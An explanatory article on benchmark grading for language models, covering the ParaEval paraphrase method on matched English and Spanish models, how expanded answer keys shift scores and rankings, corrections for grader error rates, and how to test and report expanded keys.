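In most comparisons, the models' true accuracy is unknown. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, by João Maria Janeiro and colleagues at Meta and elsewhere, avoids this problem by training models on the same content in different words. One set of models was trained on English web text and another on a Spanish translation of it, with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters per model. Each language had its own tokeniser, the component that splits text into units, and both produced units of about the same length. Another 1-billion-parameter model was trained on English text that had been machine-translated into Spanish and back.

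A fair test should give these models about the same score. But three language models rated 500 of the Spanish documents an average of 4.5 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, so the Spanish models may have missed a few facts.

The researchers' method, ParaEval, uses probability scoring. It gives each option up to five variants and scores the option by its most probable form. Claude Opus 4.6 first answers the question, and if its answer is right, that answer becomes a variant of the correct option. The model then writes short, medium and long alternatives for every option. A program removes duplicates and any variant that matches a form of a different option.

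The table shows results for the 1-billion-parameter models, averaged over three training runs. ARC consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag consists of questions about how a short passage continues. The gaps are differences between unrounded scores.

| Benchmark | English, original | Spanish, original | Gap | English, ParaEval | Spanish, ParaEval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 72.3% | 70.0% | 2.3 | 70.5% | 70.2% | 0.3 |
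| ARC-Challenge | 38.6% | 37.5% | 1.1 | 39.8% | 39.8% | 0.0 |
| HellaSwag | 44.4% | 43.6% | 0.8 | 41.3% | 41.5% | −0.2 |
| MMLU | 33.5% | 30.9% | 2.7 | 34.4% | 33.9% | 0.5 |

Every gap narrowed, although some scores fell. On ARC-Easy, rewriting the options turned 102 of the English model's wrong choices into right ones and 149 of its right choices into wrong ones. In one question, the model correctly chose "They slow down" over "They speed up", but after the rewrite it narrowly preferred "Their speed increases" to "Their speed decreases", so its original success may have depended on the wording.

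Some variants may also give hints. In a question about identifying minerals, the model chose "Weigh the mineral" over the correct option, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile". It switched to the correct option when Claude supplied the variant "Streak test", the procedure's standard name, which may be easier to associate with minerals than the original description. Two people checked 20 variants in each language and found one faulty, in English. A sample of 20 is too small to rule out an error rate as high as 25%.

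ParaEval can also overcorrect. On HellaSwag, the model trained on ordinary English originally scored 4.4 points higher than the one trained on back-translated English, but with ParaEval it scored 1.2 points lower.

The researchers also tested four existing models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5 72B, the gap between English and Spanish on MMLU fell from 7.3 to 4.1 points. These models didn't learn matched content in the two languages, so nobody knows how large the gap should be.

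### Rewriting only the correct option

The researchers also tried giving variants only to the correct option. The table shows the English models' scores. The 1-billion-parameter figures differ slightly from the averages above.

| Benchmark and model size | Original options | Variants of the correct option only | Variants of every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, 1 billion | 72.3% | 79.9% | 70.4% |
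| ARC-Challenge, 3 billion | 46.9% | 61.3% | 48.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, 8 billion | 54.4% | 68.2% | 56.7% |
| HellaSwag, 1 billion | 44.5% | 50.2% | 41.5% |
| MMLU, 1 billion | 33.3% | 62.5% | 34.0% |

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* puts this gain at 5 to 8 points in its list of contributions, but a later section gives about 8 points for the smallest model on ARC and 14 for the larger ones. The detailed results match the later figures. The range of 5 to 8 points fits the results on HellaSwag and those for the smallest model on ARC-Easy, but the gain on MMLU was about 29 points.

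Most of that 29-point gain can't come from hidden knowledge. Suppose a model knows nothing and gives every text a random probability. If each of the four options has one form, the model picks the correct one 25% of the time. If the correct option has six forms and each wrong option has one, six of the nine texts are correct, so the model scores 67%. The small model's 62.5% on MMLU is close to that. Real variants of an option tend to have similar probabilities, so the advantage should usually be smaller than in this example, but it is still unfair.

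Rewriting only the wrong options had the opposite effect, lowering ARC scores by 12 to 13 points and HellaSwag scores by 6 to 10. Giving every option the same number of variants removes most of this imbalance. The small model then gained less than a point on MMLU.

### Free answers have no options to balance

Free-response questions have no short list of wrong answers to rewrite. The model still submits one response, so a longer key doesn't give it extra guesses, and correct variants of the reference answer do no harm. But an incorrect variant can only raise the score, and there are no rewritten wrong answers to offset the increase.

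The researchers also expanded the answer keys for Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The table shows how far the English models led the Spanish ones, in percentage points. A negative number means the Spanish model led.

| Benchmark | Model size | Standard test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1 billion | 2.22 | 0.03 |
| Natural Questions | 3 billion | 1.22 | −0.59 |
| Natural Questions | 8 billion | −0.58 | −0.80 |
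| TriviaQA | 1 billion | 6.12 | 4.36 |
| TriviaQA | 3 billion | 8.87 | 6.60 |
| TriviaQA | 8 billion | 6.12 | 2.20 |

Scores rose in both languages in every case. The increase can't be attributed to the expanded key alone, because the prompts changed too. The standard test gave the models no worked examples, while the revised test gave them five, with instructions in the model's own language.

Prompts can affect the gap more than variants do. On ARC-Easy, where the researchers made the changes one at a time, the new prompts cut the gap from 5.3 points to 1.8, and ParaEval then moved it to −0.3. The same may be true of Natural Questions, but the published results don't separate the two effects.

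When a panel of three model judges graded the answers, every TriviaQA gap fell below two points. If the judges were right, the expanded keys were still missing many correct Spanish answers.

### Correcting the measured accuracy

A developer who knows a grader's error rates can work back from the measured accuracy to the true accuracy, p. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

p = (measured accuracy − FPR)/(1 − FNR − FPR).

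Suppose the original key has a false-negative rate of 0.10 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. Expansion lowers the first to 0.04 and raises the second to 0.03. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy rises from 0.722 to

0.80 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.03 = 0.774.

Of the 5.2 points gained, 4.8 come from correct responses and 0.4 from wrong ones. The formula recovers the true accuracy under either key:

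- Original key: (0.722 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.10 − 0.01) = 0.712/0.89 = 0.80
- Expanded key: (0.774 − 0.03)/(1 − 0.04 − 0.03) = 0.744/0.93 = 0.80

The developer has to measure the error rates again after expansion. Applying the original key's rates to the new score would give 0.764/0.89 = 0.858, almost six points too high.

With the same error rates, expansion doesn't help every model:

| True accuracy | Score with original key | Score with expanded key |
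|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.8% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 49.5% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 77.4% |
| 95% | 85.6% | 91.4% |

The score of the 20% model is 1.2 points too low with the original key and 1.6 points too high with the expanded one. In this example, expansion makes the score less accurate for any model below about 22%, because weak models give few correct responses for the expanded key to recover and many wrong ones that could match a bad variant.

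The formula's denominator, 1 − FNR − FPR, is called Youden's J, and it also determines how well the grader separates models. If the grader has the same error rates on two models' answers, the expected difference between their scores is J times the true difference. Here J rises from 0.89 to 0.93, so a true lead of 10 points appears as 9.3 instead of 8.9. An expansion that raises the false-positive rate more than it lowers the false-negative rate reduces J, which makes models harder to tell apart even if every score goes up.

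### When models change places

Grading error rates often differ between models. Suppose models A and B both answer 80% of questions correctly. A writes answers in the benchmark's usual style, while B tends to use equivalent forms that the original key lacks. The false-positive rate is 0.01 throughout.

| Model | FNR, original key | Score, original key | FNR, expanded key | Score, expanded key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
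| A | 0.04 | 77.0% | 0.03 | 77.8% |
| B | 0.12 | 70.6% | 0.02 | 78.6% |

Model A leads by 6.4 points with the original key, and Model B leads by 0.8 with the expanded one, but both leads come from grading error. The expanded key's error is much smaller, but a leaderboard would still show B overtaking A.

Correcting each model's score with its own error rates gives 80% for both. Correcting B's score with A's rates instead gives (0.706 − 0.01)/0.95 = 0.733, so A appears to lead by 6.7 points, slightly more than before the correction.

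Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found larger effects with a model judge, Mistral Large, on questions from MMLU-Pro. In mathematics, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had true accuracies of 73.8% and 73.5%, but the judge scored them at 77.6% and 82.2%. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but its judged accuracy was 12.7 points lower, because the judge rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct responses and only 1% of Qwen's. Correcting both scores with Qwen's error rates put Gemma 33 points behind.

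This judge had a much harder task than matching answers, because it was given only the model's reasoning, with the final choice removed, and no reference answer. Errors this large are unlikely with a good answer key, but they show the risk of a correction that assumes every model has the same error rates.

The most reliable of the corrections that Fiedler tested, PPI++, uses a separate set of labelled responses for each model:

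estimate = accuracy in the labelled sample + λ × (grader's score on the full test − grader's score on the sample).

The weight λ is small when the grader is poor, so the estimate depends mainly on the human labels. With Mistral Large as the judge, PPI++ put the two models within a point of each other in mathematics. In biology it identified the right leader, but its estimate of the lead, about 15 points, was too high.

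#### How often rankings change

Rankings have also changed when people regraded responses that had been scored against ordinary answer keys. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) compared five systems on Natural Questions. By text matching, an older system that generated answers from retrieved passages scored 59.2%, ahead of ChatGPT-3.5 at 57.9%. When people graded the same responses, ChatGPT-3.5 led, 73.0% to 68.9%. Text matching had rejected more of ChatGPT-3.5's correct answers, even though its responses only had to contain the reference answer, while the older system's had to match it exactly. On TriviaQA, text matching scored all five systems about 7 to 9 points lower than people did, but the ranking was the same.

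*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) found that human grading raised the score of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, by nearly 60%, bringing it level with the best existing systems. The paper also found that matching answers against patterns ranked the systems in the same order as human graders did, although it still rejected some correct answers. An incomplete answer key can therefore give the right ranking if it wrongly rejects answers at about the same rate for every model.

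Better comparison rules can reorder models too. When Hugging Face regraded its leaderboard, Nvidia's AceMath models took over the top of the mathematics ranking.

By contrast, *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment banking tasks, found its model ranking fairly stable. Its developers estimated how often their grader made mistakes, then simulated the effect of further random mistakes 500 times. The top two models never changed places, and none of the nine moved by more than two places. But the simulation used the same error rates for every model and treated the errors as independent, so it provides little evidence about how the ranking would change if a grader consistently favoured one model's way of writing.

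Adding questions doesn't remove this bias. With the original key in the example above, A would still lead B by about 6.4 points on a benchmark of a million questions. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) makes the same point about judges that rate response quality. If a judge systematically favours some models, adding questions only makes the measurement of that bias more precise.

### Bias towards the model that writes the variants

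If Claude writes the variants of the reference answers, the answer key may contain more of the forms that Claude models use. Correct answers from Claude models would then match more often than those from other models. The risk is probably greatest for names and phrases, where a grader has to match the wording. A program that compares numerical values will accept 0.5 for 1/2 regardless of which models wrote them.

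Janeiro and colleagues repeated parts of the ParaEval experiment with variants written by GPT and Gemini models. The table shows the English models' lead, in points, over the Spanish ones.

| Benchmark and model size | Original options | Claude's variants | GPT's variants | Gemini's variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, 1 billion | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, 3 billion | 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
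| HellaSwag, 1 billion | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| HellaSwag, 8 billion | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* concludes that the method doesn't depend on which model writes the variants. That holds reasonably well for ARC and MMLU. On HellaSwag, GPT's and Gemini's variants barely reduced the gap, so the larger reduction from Claude's variants may depend on something particular to them.

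The experiment also doesn't test whether a model benefits from variants written by its own family. The matched models were new ones the researchers had trained. The large models included OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, but the researchers tested it only with Claude's variants.

Machine-written variants could also introduce bias if they resemble machine-translated text. The Spanish models and the back-translated English model learned from such text, while the ordinary English models learned from the original web text, so the variants could help the first group more. ParaEval would then narrow the gaps partly by replacing one wording preference with another, which might help explain the overcorrection on HellaSwag. Variants written by people would help test this.

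To test an answer key for family bias, a developer could have Claude and GPT each write a key, then use both keys to grade responses from both families. Suppose the false-negative rates were:

| Responses from | Key written by Claude | Key written by GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4% | 6% |
| GPT | 7% | 5% |

Each family loses two points fewer when graded with its own key. Neither key is clearly more accurate overall, but the choice of key would determine which family looked better. Combining the two keys after the usual checks should reduce the bias between these families, though a third family might still be at a disadvantage.

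### Testing an expanded key

A developer can test an expanded key as follows:

1. Fix the original key, the expanded key and the grader's settings before collecting any test responses.
2. Collect responses from several model families, including the one that wrote the variants. Grade them all with both keys and save which entry each response matched.
3. Draw a random sample from each model's accepted and rejected responses. Have people label them without seeing the model's name or the grader's verdict.
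4. Estimate both error rates for each model under each key, with confidence intervals.
5. Test the grader on near misses, such as answers with the wrong sign, the wrong unit or a missing root.

Labelling every response that only the expanded key accepts is also worthwhile. In the worked example, 1,000 responses would include about 52 of these, 48 correct and four wrong. The labels show exactly how the new entries changed the grading, but they don't identify correct responses that both keys reject.

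Rejected responses contain most of the false negatives, so a developer may want to label a larger share of them. The developer then has to scale each group back to its real size when calculating the false-negative rate. Suppose the original key accepts 722 of 1,000 responses, of which 720 are correct, and rejects 278, of which 80 are correct. Its false-negative rate is 80/800, or 10%. If the developer labels 200 responses from each group and pools them without scaling, the rate appears to be about 22%.

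Near misses need a separate result because they are harder to grade correctly than most wrong responses, so adding them to the random sample would make the false-positive rate look too high. If the grader rejects all 300 near misses in a test, its true acceptance rate for that kind of near miss is probably below 1%.

#### How many responses to label

To estimate a rate r to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a developer needs roughly

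n = 1.96² × r(1 − r)/d².

For a false-negative rate of about 4% and a margin of two percentage points, this gives 1.96² × 0.04 × 0.96/0.02² ≈ 369 correct responses. If the model is right 80% of the time, a random sample of 461 responses should contain about 369 correct ones and 92 wrong ones.

With only 92 wrong responses, a false-positive rate of 3% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Reducing the margin to two points would take 280 wrong responses, which would require a random sample of 1,400 responses. Whether the larger sample is worthwhile depends on how the developer will use the rate.

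Lee and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to combine these uncertainties. Without their adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected accuracy is

[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² × FNR(1 − FNR)/m₁]/J²,

where s is the measured accuracy on n test responses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct responses in a separate labelled sample.

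In the worked example, 1,000 test responses and a labelled sample of 461 give a corrected accuracy of 80%, plus or minus 3.4 points. Raising the number of wrong responses in the sample from 92 to 280 would reduce the margin only to 3.3 points, because wrong responses are a small part of this model's output. For a weak model, the false-positive rate matters more. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten correct and ten wrong responses, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labelling.

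Comparing two models requires more data than scoring one. If each corrected score has a margin of error of 3.4 points and the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a margin of about 4.8 points, so a two-point lead could easily be chance. Both models answer the same questions, which usually narrows the margin. To take advantage of this, Fiedler repeatedly resamples the questions and keeps the two models' responses to each one together.

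#### What to publish

Many papers leave out even the basic uncertainty in a score. In an audit of 628 papers, Anand found that only 46–67% reported uncertainty of any kind. Gupta and Joshi propose a list of items that researchers should report about graders used in reinforcement learning. Most of them also suit a benchmark with an expanded answer key:

| Item from Gupta and Joshi | What to report for an expanded key |
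|---|---|
| Grader's identity, version and extraction settings | The same, plus the key's version, the model and prompt that wrote the variants, and the checks they passed |
| Both error rates, with intervals, on the model's own responses | Both rates for each model, under the original and expanded keys |
| Adversarial tests | Share of near misses accepted, by type |
| Invalid-response rate | Share of responses with no extracted answer or no verdict |
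| More than one model family | Results for the family that wrote the variants and for others |
| Results by problem and category | Error rates by type of answer, and the questions whose grades changed most |
| Audited reference answers | Which reference answers someone checked, and how |
| Released verdicts and code | Responses, verdicts, matched entries and human labels |

Publishing every model's raw score under both the original and expanded keys lets readers see which models gained from the expansion. If one model gains far more than the rest, the labelled responses can show whether the new entries credited correct answers that the original key had missed or accepted wrong ones. Corrected scores should appear beside the raw ones, along with the error rates used to correct them.

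The developer should also give the key a version number and leave that version unchanged. If someone later finds a bad variant, the developer should correct it in a new version and can then regrade all the saved responses. Scores from different versions are not directly comparable, even when only a few entries differ, because those entries may affect one model much more than another.
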